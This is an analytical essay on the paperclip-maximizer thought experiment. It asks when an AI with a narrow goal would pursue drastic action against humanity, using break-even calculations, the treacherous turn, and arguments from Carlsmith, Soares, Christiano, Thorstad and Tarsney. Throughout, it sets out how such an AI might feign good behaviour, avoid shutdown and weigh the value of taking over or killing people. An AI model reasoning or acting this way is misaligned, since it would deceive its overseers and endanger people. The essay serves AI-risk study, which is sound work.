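# Would an AI with a narrow goal ignore drastic actions until it could carry them out?

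## What exactly is the question?

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It dates from 2003, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the risks of advanced AI, mentioned it on a mailing list and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, included it in a paper. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) describes a superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field) that turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Nobody programmed it to harm people, but they die because a planet turned into factories has no room for them.

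In a remark people still quote, Yudkowsky later said that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, credits the remark to his 2008 chapter on AI and global risk. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he restated it by saying that to a paperclip maximizer, leaving you alive is an opportunity cost, meaning the value of the best alternative you pass up (Caplan 2016).

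This argument probably depends more on the other resources people use, and on their ability to interfere, than on the vivid example of the atoms in their bodies. People occupy land, burn fuel and eat. In the LessWrong Wiki's account, humanity dies as a side effect, once the machine has used up the resources that people need to live. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a forum post about an AI that is merely indifferent to people, points to the energy in the biosphere. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, notes in a footnote that humans might be threats to such a machine and are certainly physical resources. In this report, *drastic action* means any action that would kill or disempower people on a large scale, whether or not the AI uses their bodies as material.

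### Why paperclips

Bostrom used the example twice in the 2003 paper. He first used it to illustrate the claim that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives, since a superintelligence could have a "completely arbitrary" goal and resist any attempt to alter it. Some pages later, he used it to illustrate an accident in which a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) reported that Bostrom wanted to expose flaws in how people picture superintelligence. They expect a hostile organisation to program software to conquer the world, so they overlook the possibility of a powerful nonhuman agent with no evil motive and no common sense.

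Paperclips suit that purpose because nobody is afraid of them. The LessWrong Wiki adds that nobody is likely to build an AI devoted to making paperclips, and that the goal is less emotionally charged than curing cancer or winning wars. *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), Salon's interview with Bostrom, points out that the goal could be anything.

According to a historical note in the Alignment Forum's entry on the subject, many readers took the story to be about people who give an AI the wrong instruction, which researchers call an outer alignment failure. Yudkowsky has since said he meant it to illustrate an inner alignment failure, in which people give the AI some other goal but its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to a human.

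Neither man offered the story as a forecast. Bostrom called his paper a "cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas". Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of the later chapter, complained about storytellers who announce that AIs will attack humans with robot armies, or that AIs will cure cancer. He wrote that the real task is to bring about one particular AI whose good effects somebody can legitimately assert. He called one common mistake the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake: a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of them. The mistake is to infer what the machine will do from what it could do, without considering whether it has any motive to do it. People make the same mistake when they conclude that a powerful enough AI will wipe out humanity because it could.

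This question concerns an AI that has a motive for drastic action but does not yet have the power to carry it out. It has a motive at least in the minimal sense that using the matter in human bodies would, in principle, further its goal. What does the AI do while it lacks that power, and what does it do once it has it?

### An AI that manages a paperclip factory

The concepts are easier to understand with a less powerful AI than Bostrom's. Suppose an AI manages a paperclip factory. It orders the steel wire, schedules the machines, sets prices, books repairs and decides where the profits go. It can send email and authorize purchases, but it cannot build a robot or run a power station, and the owners can switch it off at any time. It cares about how many paperclips come to exist. The owners may have specified that goal carelessly, or it may have emerged by accident during training.

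This AI has a *narrow goal*, one that gives weight to one kind of outcome and none to anything else, such as human life. Such a goal can sound noble. The LessWrong Wiki gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to eliminate cancer, which it could do by vaporising everybody. Bostrom imagines an agent with a modest-sounding goal, to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still raise the probability that it really has 32 by testing them repeatedly, and it can keep acquiring resources for more tests as long as no other action scores higher.

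"Scores" here means *expected value*, the standard measure for a plan whose result is uncertain. It is the sum of the values of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one supplier will certainly deliver wire for 10 million clips. A cheaper one will deliver wire for 14 million with probability 0.8, and otherwise goes bankrupt and delivers nothing. The cheaper supplier has an expected value of 0.8 × 14 million = 11.2 million clips, so the AI chooses it. The AI would score a plan to seize all the steel in the country the same way. Deaths would affect the score only if they changed the number of clips, for instance because the army came and shut the factory.

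The *best ordinary plan* is the one that serves the goal best without drastic action. For an AI of roughly human ability, the LessWrong Wiki suggests collecting paperclips, earning money to buy them, or starting to manufacture them. A drastic plan is profitable if it serves the goal better than the best ordinary plan, and whether it does depends on the odds and the stakes. A plan is *feasible* when the AI could carry it out with a substantial chance of success. Feasible is a weaker condition than profitable, since a feasible plan can still yield fewer paperclips than the best ordinary plan.

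The AI chooses from its *option set*, the plans that it can both think of and carry out at a given time. Bostrom (2003) gives the basic rule that an agent judges its options at each moment by their consequences for the goals it holds at that moment. Its conduct can therefore change a great deal while its goal stays the same, because more money, better equipment or a cleverer planner enlarges the option set, and a different plan may then be best. In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2004) discussed an exchange about such a machine. One line in it reads "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated". Keith Henson, another list member, had objected that a machine which started thinking about what paperclips are for might switch to plastic, start making report covers and then reconsider whether papers need to be held together at all. Bostrom's reasoning supports the constant target, since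 an agent that wants X will not willingly become one that wants Y, because that would make X less likely. He limits this to agents with a definite top goal, which the factory AI has by stipulation, and allows that humans may have none.

Thinking of plans takes time and computation, though. Twenty orders can go through a single machine in about 2.4 quintillion different sequences, and that count leaves out options such as opening a second factory. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an agent, AIXI, that takes every computable hypothesis about the world into account, but no computer can run it. Real planners do *bounded search*, which means they examine only some of the possible plans. Sometimes an agent does better by thinking less. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently, and then digests part of its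 own brain.

Two limits on how far ahead an agent looks are easy to confuse. The *planning horizon* is how far ahead it works out the consequences of its actions. The *horizon of concern* is how far ahead outcomes still matter to its goal. The factory AI might simulate only the next thirty days but have a goal that counts every clip until the end of time. It would then care about what happens in 2100 without having worked out how its actions today affect that. Or it might be able to forecast the steel market decades ahead but have a goal that counts only clips made before this financial year ends.

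Concern for later outcomes can also fade gradually. A *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of an outcome for each step of delay. With a yearly factor of γ, a clip that appears t years from now counts as γ^t of a clip today. A clip ten years off counts as about 0.35 of a clip if γ is 0.9, and about 0.90 if γ is 0.99. Bostrom argues that discounting need not make an agent eventually stop wanting more resources, because the present cost of obtaining resources in the far future shrinks towards zero by the same factor as their present value.

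The last concept is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The factory AI can use money and steel, and it makes no clips while switched off. An AI that wanted to calculate decimals of pi would want a different factory, but it too would have a use for money and for staying switched on. Bostrom cautions that the thesis predicts which means an agent will value, but not which specific actions it will take to get them. For example, an agent could acquire steel by buying it or by stealing it. He also notes that agents without the technology to acquire resources easily may often find that expansion isn't worth the effort.

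### Four ways of not doing it

Near the end of the 2012 paper, Bostrom describes an agent that wants to calculate decimals of pi and has so far acted cooperatively. He writes that its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it expected to get more decimals by destroying the human species than by continuing as before. This conditional is close to a tautology for an agent that constantly compares all its options. It leaves open what a less thorough agent would do, and what any agent does before the condition holds.

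People often fill that space with a sentence like "it would dismiss drastic actions until it can carry them out". The sentence sounds like one claim, but it covers at least four states of affairs in the factory. ("Thinks" is shorthand here for what the system computes and implies nothing about an inner life.)

The AI may *not consider* the plan. In that case, it compares wire suppliers and shift patterns, but its search never produces an option that involves taking over the country's steel, so it has nothing of that kind to reject.

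The AI may *reject* a drastic plan. It thinks of the plan, estimates that the attempt would almost certainly fail and lead its owners to switch it off, and scores the plan below its ordinary work. It doesn't keep the plan in mind for later, but if the odds change and it scores the plan again, it may decide differently.

The AI may *postpone* the drastic action. It works out that the plan would fail today but would probably succeed years from now, and it intends to act then. If it also behaves well in the meantime because this keeps it running and trusted, AI-risk researchers call this a treacherous turn.

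Or the plan may be *ruled out*, meaning that the AI has learned to exclude it no matter how many clips it would produce. The AI could have learned this, for example, from training that penalised every scheme that would hurt people.

| | What the AI thinks now | What it does now | What it does once the plan is feasible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not considered | Nothing; its search has not produced the plan | Follows the best ordinary plan | Carries on as before, unless its search reaches the plan; then weighs it like any other |
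| Rejected | "This yields fewer clips than ordinary business" | Follows the best ordinary plan | Weighs it again if something prompts it to, and acts if the plan now yields more clips |
| Postponed | "This will yield more clips later" | Follows the best ordinary plan for now, and may prepare | Carries it out when waiting longer no longer pays |
| Ruled out | "Not this", or nothing at all | Follows the best ordinary plan | Still refrains, for as long as what it learned holds |

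Read literally, the sentence about dismissing drastic actions describes only the AI that rejects the plan. An AI can't dismiss a plan it hasn't considered, and one that postpones the plan has already adopted it. If training has ruled the plan out, the word "until" is wrong, because becoming able to carry out the plan would not lead the AI to pursue it.

The owners mostly see what the AI does now, so they would have trouble telling these four cases apart. In all of them, the factory makes paperclips and nobody gets hurt. The cases differ in what would happen if something changed. If the AI searched much more widely, it might find a plan it had merely not considered, but a plan that training has ruled out should stay out. If the odds of success rose, an AI that had rejected the plan might accept it, but one that has ruled it out would not. An AI that is postponing the plan, unlike one that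 has rejected it, would give up some clips today to keep its chance open.

The same AI can also move from one state to another. The factory AI's planner might at first be too crude to produce the plan. After an upgrade, it might produce the plan but reject it because it was unlikely to work. After a second upgrade, it might see far enough ahead to postpone the plan instead. Its goal and its daily output of clips would stay the same throughout.

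## When does a drastic plan pay by the AI's own goal?

An AI that has thought of a drastic plan still has to compare it with ordinary business. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, complains that people arguing about AI takeover often rush this step. He thinks they assume too quickly, on the basis of instrumental convergence, that an AI that pursues goals will try to take over the world. He adds that he was somewhat guilty of this in his own earlier report.

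Carlsmith compares the AI's favourite takeover plan with its "best benign alternative", meaning its best ordinary plan. The result depends on how satisfied the AI is with that alternative and on its ambition, or how much it values the world it would control after a successful takeover. It also depends on the chance of success, how bad a failed attempt would be by the AI's own standards, and the AI's inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing. A person may want the money in a bank but not take it because of an inhibition about stealing. Carlsmith's *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) applies the same comparison to any attempt to gain power in unintended ways, using the example of an employee deciding whether to hack her company's payment system.

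Whether an AI has reason to take over depends on how much it wants what the takeover would actually leave it with. Someone who would like to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom may not want the ruins left after bombing it flat. Likewise, the factory AI may gain little from a war for the steelworks if the war would destroy the steelworks.

### The break-even chance

For an AI with a narrow goal, the comparison comes down to a sum in paperclips. Let V_ordinary be the expected number of clips from the best ordinary plan, V_success the number if the drastic plan works, and V_failure the number if it fails. If the plan works with probability p, its expected value is

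p × V_success + (1 − p) × V_failure.

The plan pays when this is greater than V_ordinary. Solving for p gives the break-even chance:

p* = (V_ordinary − V_failure) / (V_success − V_failure).

The numerator is what the AI would lose by trying and failing, compared with carrying on as before. The denominator is how much better success would be for its goal than failure.

Suppose the ordinary plan is worth 100 million clips. If the owners respond to a failed attempt by switching the AI off for good, V_failure is 0. If they take away only a tenth of its business, V_failure is 90 million.

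| Value of success | Break-even chance if failure leaves 0 | Break-even chance if failure leaves 90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 110 | 91% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.001% |

If a drastic plan would gain an AI only a tenth more clips, and failure would lose it everything, the AI has to be at least 91% sure of success for the plan to be worth trying. Its owners are safe as long as they keep about a one-in-ten chance of stopping it. But if success would bring a million times as many clips, the plan serves the AI's goal even if it fails 9,998 times out of 10,000. The risk of failure therefore protects people much less when the goal is open-ended than when the extra gain is small.

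"As many paperclips as possible" is about as open-ended as a goal can be. A paperclip weighs roughly a gram, and the world makes nearly two billion tonnes of steel a year. A business that bought all of that steel for a thousand years would produce about 2 × 10^18 paperclips. The Earth contains roughly 2 × 10^24 kg of iron, enough for 2 × 10^27 paperclips. A plan to convert the planet would therefore match the business in expected paperclips if it had a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

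When the gain is small, a drastic plan becomes feasible before it becomes better than ordinary business. With a goal like this, the plan is better than ordinary business even when its odds are too low for anyone to call it feasible. The AI might still wait for better odds, an option the formula doesn't include.

The owners can change these numbers, sometimes by accident. If they announce that they will scrap the AI next month, its ordinary plan might be worth 5 instead of 100. With success at 110 and failure at 0, the break-even chance of success then falls from 91% to less than 5%, because the AI would lose little by failing. Carlsmith distinguishes between option control, which shapes what an AI can do and what follows if it fails, and motivation control, which shapes what it wants. He thinks people working on alignment focus too much on cases that rely entirely on one or the other. Societies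 use both to prevent theft, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

A strictly narrow goal includes no inhibitions, but a real system might have some. Suppose the AI counts the unpleasantness of a successful takeover as a loss of 10. If success is worth 110, the takeover is now worth 100, the same as ordinary business, so even certain success would give the AI no reason to attempt it. If success is worth a million, losing 10 hardly changes the result. Only an inhibition that grows with the value of success, or that no number of clips can outweigh, would still stop the AI.

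### When failure drops out of the sum

Bostrom argues that a modest goal may not keep people safe, even though it seems to leave the AI little to gain. His example is an AI that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips, and Carlsmith examines a version with a single clip. Suppose the AI is 99.9% sure that its clip exists and could become 99.9999% sure by taking over the world's laboratories. If it tries and fails, someone destroys the clip. To break even, the takeover needs a 0.999 / 0.999999, or about 99.9%, chance of success. As Carlsmith points out, even a 1% risk of losing the clip makes the takeover look unattractive. Bostrom's example therefore works only if the AI can conquer the world with almost no risk of losing the clips.

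According to Carlsmith, the classic argument for AI takeover assumes throughout that the AI can take over very easily, in many different ways, and with almost no chance of failure. When p is close to 1, V_failure hardly matters, and the plan is worthwhile if V_success is even slightly greater than V_ordinary. Having many routes also lets the AI choose one that avoids whatever inhibitions it has. If success is much less certain, or depends on a few specific routes such as hacking data centres, the details of the AI's goals and options matter again. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have such an advantage if capabilities rose extremely fast. He doesn't think this is obvious, though, because somewhat weaker AIs would exist by then, and people could use them to improve security and monitor the new system.

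The value of the ordinary plan may also rise as the AI becomes more capable. A commenter under Carlsmith's 2024 essay argues that an AI could sell its services, get rich lawfully and buy a huge number of paperclips. War wastes resources and gives everyone else, including other AIs, a reason to fight back. If trade brought the AI 99% of what conquest would, and a failed conquest would leave it with nothing, conquest would need a 99% chance of success to break even. Another reader expects such an AI to place almost no value on the best benign alternative, in which case the break-even chance would be close to zero.

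Who is right depends on the goal. Trade could easily supply 99% of what an AI wants if its goal is a large but limited number of clips, but not if its goal is to turn the whole planet into clips, because people would refuse to sell. A drastic plan can also be nonviolent and legal. One reply in the thread imagines AIs that get politicians to permit heat pollution and then cover the ocean floor with self-replicating factories until the oceans boil.

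### What is human matter worth?

The factory AI would gain a huge amount by seizing a planet's iron, but very little from the atoms in human bodies. Eight billion people at about 50 kg each weigh 4 × 10^11 kg, while the Earth weighs 6 × 10^24 kg, about 15 trillion times as much. An adult body also contains only three or four grams of iron, so humanity contains something like 25,000 tonnes, which the world's steelworks produce in under ten minutes.

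Suppose an AI already controlled the rest of the planet and would lose all of it if an attack on humanity failed. The attack would be worth making for people's bodies alone only if the risk of failure were below one in 15 trillion. By contrast, an AI that controls a single factory gets far more from people as customers, suppliers and repair crews than it could get from the iron in their bodies.

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), nevertheless argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a truly indifferent AI would kill everyone. He thinks such an AI would strip the Earth if the biosphere contained more energy than the AI would use to get it. Having more resources elsewhere wouldn't change this, because the AI could mine the asteroids as well. Even a slight head start would be valuable to an AI that wants to expand through space, because distant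 galaxies are continually receding out of reach.

Soares also gives reasons an AI might kill people that don't involve using their bodies. If the AI encloses the sun to collect its energy, the Earth freezes. People who have just built one superintelligence might build another, and he expects killing them to be easier than policing them forever or protecting everything the AI owns from a rival. He doesn't expect trade to save them either, because a capable enough AI could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. He compares this to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car was invented, and thinks the remaining ones are there because some people like horses.

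Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied that Soares should use numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth habitable would slow the AI's expansion by perhaps a month, and it would lose a minuscule share of what it could eventually reach. A moderately advanced civilisation could devote much less than a trillionth of its resources to security and keep humanity's chance of seriously inconveniencing it much lower than one in a billion.

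When the stakes are that small, Christiano argues, even a very weak preference about people decides how an AI treats them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on the environment, on animals and on gods they don't believe in. He therefore put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, and complained that the post explained poorly why it wasn't 1%. He thinks the deaths would most likely come from fighting. Warring AIs might take people's resources because a few days' lead could decide who wins, and a weak AI might carry out threats or be unable to neutralise people without killing them.

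Soares replied that he didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage more easily than Christiano believes. He accepted that an AI might care slightly about something resembling humans, but suspected that it would build optimised imitations of humans instead of sparing the real ones. He also said repeatedly that his post was only about AIs that don't care about humans at all.

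An AI with a strictly narrow goal lacks the weak preferences that Christiano counts on. It would collect another trillionth of the available resources if doing so used up less than that. But on Christiano's figures, it would have almost everything else before the matter in human bodies was worth collecting. It would have a reason to act much earlier against people who can interfere with it, since its owners could stop its paperclip production on any day. An AI that is too weak to win can't remove that threat, and if nobody can hurt it, it gains little by trying. The motive to remove people should therefore be strongest in between, when the AI could probably beat them but they could still interfere with it.

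### The regional allocation model

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) had earlier expressed the argument about net energy in mathematics. It models a universe divided into regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. An action may consume or produce resources, and some actions require particular resources. When the agent halts, each region is scored by its state and the scores are added up. The agent follows whichever feasible strategy leads to the highest total.

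An agent is indifferent to a region if every possible state of that region gets the same score, but it might still have a use for what is there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in a region that returns everything the agent puts in and at some point yields something extra. For example, solar panels take energy to make but later produce more than that. Their main theorem concerns an agent that is indifferent to a region with a cheap lunch. If the extra resources would let the agent score higher elsewhere than it could without them, and getting them doesn't tie up anything it needs for that better plan, then every optimal strategy involves extracting resources from the region.

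This holds even if the agent cares a little about the region. Suppose the region's best and worst states differ by 5 points in the agent's scoring. If the agent can gain more than 5 points elsewhere with what it extracts, every optimal strategy still involves extraction.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, each of which is a 0, a 1 or an X (disorder). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can use a unit of energy to flip a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible, but values them more in some regions than in others. If it places no value on a region and there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere, it burns every bit in that region, or all but one. If it does value the region, it turns the bits there into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0. Either way, anyone who lived there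 and liked the original pattern would lose it.

Taking people's resources serves the AI's goal when it uses up less than it gains. Suppose the people in a region hold resources worth 5 units to the AI, and it would use up 6 units overcoming their defences. The AI leaves them alone or trades with them. If better technology reduces that to 4 units, it strips the region, although its goal is the same and the region is no richer than before. MIRI explains in *New paper* (2015), its announcement of the work, that such agents trade and cooperate only as long as this brings them more than taking the resources by force or other means. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trade may well be the easiest way to get resources from people, provided the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

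They doubt that the resources needed for a drastic plan would protect people from a superintelligence, because the Earth is so rich in energy. A square metre of land receives around 10^7 joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre holds around 10^8 joules of chemical energy. Burning every living thing on a piece of land would therefore yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. Because the sunlight keeps coming, the land is worth more in the long run than the people and forests on it, which would mostly be in the way.

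The model leaves out several things that matter to a weak AI. Each action has a fixed result, so an attempt can't fail by bad luck. This means p equals 1, and any net gain is enough. The agent also finds the best strategy, no matter how many strategies there are. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their model is unsuited to working out when an agent with limited reasoning ability would start to behave this way.

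### Useful for a goal, and actually pursued

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks theorems like these add little to the case for worrying about AI. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) says everybody already knew that an agent that doesn't care about humanity won't treat it well. He gives the example that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. He wants an argument that covers a wide range of agents, including ones that do care about people.

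In a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that something like power would help an agent achieve its goals. The second, stronger claim is that the agent will pursue power. The third and strongest is that it will pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if it succeeds. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

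An agent with a narrow goal would not have these reasons for not robbing the bank. It might still not rob the bank, even if doing so would be useful for its goal, because the attempt might fail, ordinary business might pay better, or the agent might never have thought of robbery. Thorstad's distinction between useful and pursued actions therefore matters most for whether anyone will build an AI with a goal this narrow. He allows that training may give AIs somewhat wrong goals, but says nobody has shown that the errors will be large enough to lead to catastrophe.

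As an illustration, Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research, and it said it would not, on moral grounds. This is fair evidence that a system can recognise what is wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence of what a system would do if it actually chose plans by how well they served a goal, since GPT-4o was only answering a question.

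Thorstad also objects that the regional model says nothing about the people who design the agent. Someone has to decide how much each region of the bit universe counts, and he thinks it would be simple to give the human region a high weight. The agent would then bring resources into that region instead of taking them out. Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly anticipated this. Their agent rearranges even a region it values highly until it contains as many 1s as possible, so a high weight helps people only if it is attached to something they value. They believe human preferences are too complicated for this to happen by luck. Thorstad replies that this may be an important claim but that their theorems don't support it. He is right, because the claim is about how hard it is to specify goals, and the model takes the goal as given.

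Some of Thorstad's suggested fixes change the break-even calculation. One is to cap how much any outcome can be worth. If the cap is 120, the ordinary plan is worth 100 and failure is worth 0, the drastic plan needs at least an 83% chance of success to break even, however many clips it would produce. Making the AI averse to risk would also raise the threshold. Neither change would stop an AI from choosing the drastic plan if it was practically certain to succeed.

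He also suggests that the agent estimate the probability that people would judge an act morally non-catastrophic, then multiply the act's value by that probability or its square. Suppose success is worth a million, failure is worth nothing, and the AI estimates this probability at one in a thousand for its drastic plan. If it multiplies by the probability, success is worth 1,000, and the plan is still worth trying when its chance of success is above 10%. If it multiplies by the square, success is worth 1, and the plan is never worth trying. The protection depends on how accurate the estimate is, and an AI searching for high scores may find plans whose harm it underestimates.

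### What can be predicted without knowing the goal

Other theorems are meant to predict what an agent will do when nobody knows its goal. In one, Alexander Turner and colleagues count possible goals and find that most favour keeping options open. Shutdown leaves an agent with a single option, so most goals favour avoiding it. In response, Thorstad imagines Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that an agent can wander through forever but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same way of counting implies that most agents would enter voluntarily. Anyone who thinks a clever agent would notice that these states are much the same also has reason to doubt that counting states predicts how it would respond to shutdown.

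The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that most goals favour power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he considers an agent that maximises expected value and whose goal is drawn at random, without favouring any outcome over another. He measures the agent's power in a situation by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the agent's control in every direction, so that it can do better whatever its goal, the agent will almost certainly choose it. More money or energy could come close to extending its control in this way.

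Few real choices are like that, because most actions close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney therefore also compares positions by the size of the range, regardless of which outcomes it contains. A random agent is at least as likely to choose the position with the larger range as the one with the smaller range, and on a stricter definition of "larger" it is more likely to. But many pairs of positions can't be ranked on any of these definitions, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power could reliably predict what a random agent would choose.

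His proof compares two kinds of influence. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the rest with a chance of about 8%. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first position, because it can eliminate the disaster. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, because the first would give it only about an 11% chance of getting what it wants. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on the agent's goal. An AI that wants 32 clips is more like the first agent, while one that wants as many clips as possible is more like the second, because almost every future is nearly worthless to it compared with a planet made of clips.

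An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such an agent can't do better than absolute power, whatever its goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. He expects it to tempt most such agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it has very large downsides. In a world more like the present one, where even the strongest agents can't hope for absolute power and seeking power is risky, he thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what AIs will do. Agents can also sometimes gain power without taking it from others. For example, if everyone sharing a pizza would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza.

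Tarsney says it would be most interesting to know how likely a superintelligent agent would be to seek power when its chance of success was limited and failure would have serious consequences. He leaves that calculation to future research because it requires assumptions about the agent's goals and the losses and risks it would face. In the paperclip example, we know the factory AI's goal, but the AI would still have to estimate its chance of beating its owners and what they would do to it if it lost.

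## Would a limited search leave the plan out?

An AI can compare a drastic plan with ordinary business only if the plan comes up in its search. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith lists this as a separate condition, "takeover-inclusive search". The AI has to know enough about the world to see how it might take over and what it would gain, and its search then has to reach a plan for taking over. He describes two ways this condition can fail.

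Sometimes the plan is bad by the AI's own standards. If someone asks you to fetch a coffee, you probably don't consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it. Carlsmith suggests that this idea never occurs to you partly because you would reject it immediately, so it isn't worth the mental effort. In other cases, the AI would have chosen the plan if it had thought of it. Carlsmith's example is a sociopath without guilt who never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbour's flat, which is a mistake by the sociopath's own standards because the robbery would be very profitable.

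The two omissions look the same until somebody mentions the idea. The person fetching coffee still wouldn't try to take over the world, but the sociopath might burgle the neighbour's flat. An AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible is more like the sociopath, because a drastic plan can serve that goal even if it is very unlikely to succeed.

### When is a plan worth thinking about?

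Rational metareasoning is a computer science theory of when to stop thinking. It treats each piece of thinking, such as simulating one more sequence of moves in a game, as an action that uses resources and may improve the agent's decision. The *value of computation* is the improvement the agent expects in its decision, minus a penalty for the resources used. According to *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), those resources are usually time or energy, and an agent should stop thinking and act when no computation has a positive value.

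Further thinking can improve a decision only if it could change that decision. *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses the example of deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Another simulation of the storm would be useless if no result would change the list of cities.

Suppose the factory AI could search for a way to seize the country's steel. A workable plan would be worth 1,000 more than its best ordinary plan, after allowing for the risk of failure. Searching would lose it 0.01, because the computer could have used that time on the production schedule. If the AI gives the search a one-in-a-million chance of finding a workable plan, the expected gain is 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001. That is a tenth of the loss, so the AI doesn't search.

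Later the AI has more money and a better planner, and it estimates the chance at one in ten thousand. The expected gain from searching is now 0.1, ten times what the AI gives up by searching, so it examines the plan. It will most likely find nothing workable and go back to ordering wire.

At the lower odds, the AI was right not to look, though there was a one-in-a-million chance that it missed a plan it would have chosen. This case falls between Carlsmith's two examples, because the omission was reasonable but the plan might have been good. The AI's low estimate protected people, but that estimate can rise. The value lost to thinking can also fall. If it dropped from 0.01 to 0.0001, the search would be worthwhile even at one in a million.

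With a completely open-ended goal, this protection almost disappears. Suppose using an hour of computing means making 1,000 fewer paperclips, and converting the Earth would yield 2 × 10^27. The AI can expect a net gain from spending the hour on that idea if the chance of finding a workable plan is better than one in two trillion trillion. An AI that followed the theory strictly would look into converting the planet almost as soon as it could form the idea. It would also have reason to investigate a vast number of other far-fetched schemes that could yield as many paperclips. Since it couldn't examine them all, it would need some way of choosing between them, and it might not get to the drastic plan until later.

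*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves a limit on how long an ideal agent will think. On average, the agent performs no more computations than the value of knowing the answer outright divided by the utility lost to each computation. If each computation loses 0.01 and knowing the answer is worth 0.1, the limit is ten computations. If knowing the answer is worth 0.001, the limit is 0.1, so the agent doesn't start. The limit applies only to the average. When results keep cancelling each other out, an ideal agent may keep thinking after it has lost more than the decision was worth, since stopping wouldn't recover the loss.

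An agent's fallback also affects which options it should think about. Hay and colleagues give an example with a fallback of known value and two uncertain options. The riskier option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and the safer one is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Finding out the value of either option subtracts 0.2 from the agent's result. If the fallback is worth 2, neither option can beat it, so the agent has no reason to investigate them. If the fallback is worth 1, the agent should investigate the safer option first. But if the fallback is worth 0, the agent should investigate the riskier option, because it would prefer the safer option to the fallback whichever value the safer option had. Owners who make an AI's ordinary prospects worse may therefore give it a reason to think about risky options it would otherwise have ignored.

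### Shortcuts that overlook too much

Real systems can only approximate the ideal, because deciding what to think about can be at least as hard as solving the original problem. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) notes that most recent studies either assume some approximation or are limited to small problems.

A common shortcut is to judge each computation as if it were the last. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald used this shortcut in a program for the board game Othello to choose what to examine. The program soundly beat a standard search program that scored positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions. But they also showed that the shortcut's assumption is "untenable in general". Hay and colleagues explain that it tends to make an agent stop computing too early, because changing the agent's mind often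 takes more than one computation.

A drastic plan is the kind this shortcut would miss. Suppose the factory AI would need to find out whether it could run the steelworks without people, keep the power on, and prevent its owners from switching it off. No single answer would persuade it to act, so the shortcut gives the first question a value of zero and the AI never starts. If finding each answer takes 0.01 off the total value and having all three would add 0.1, the AI makes the same mistake as the sociopath. Hay and colleagues also proved that an agent using this shortcut never investigates a question when the ideal agent would stop thinking, so the shortcut won't make the AI examine a plan that isn't worth examining.

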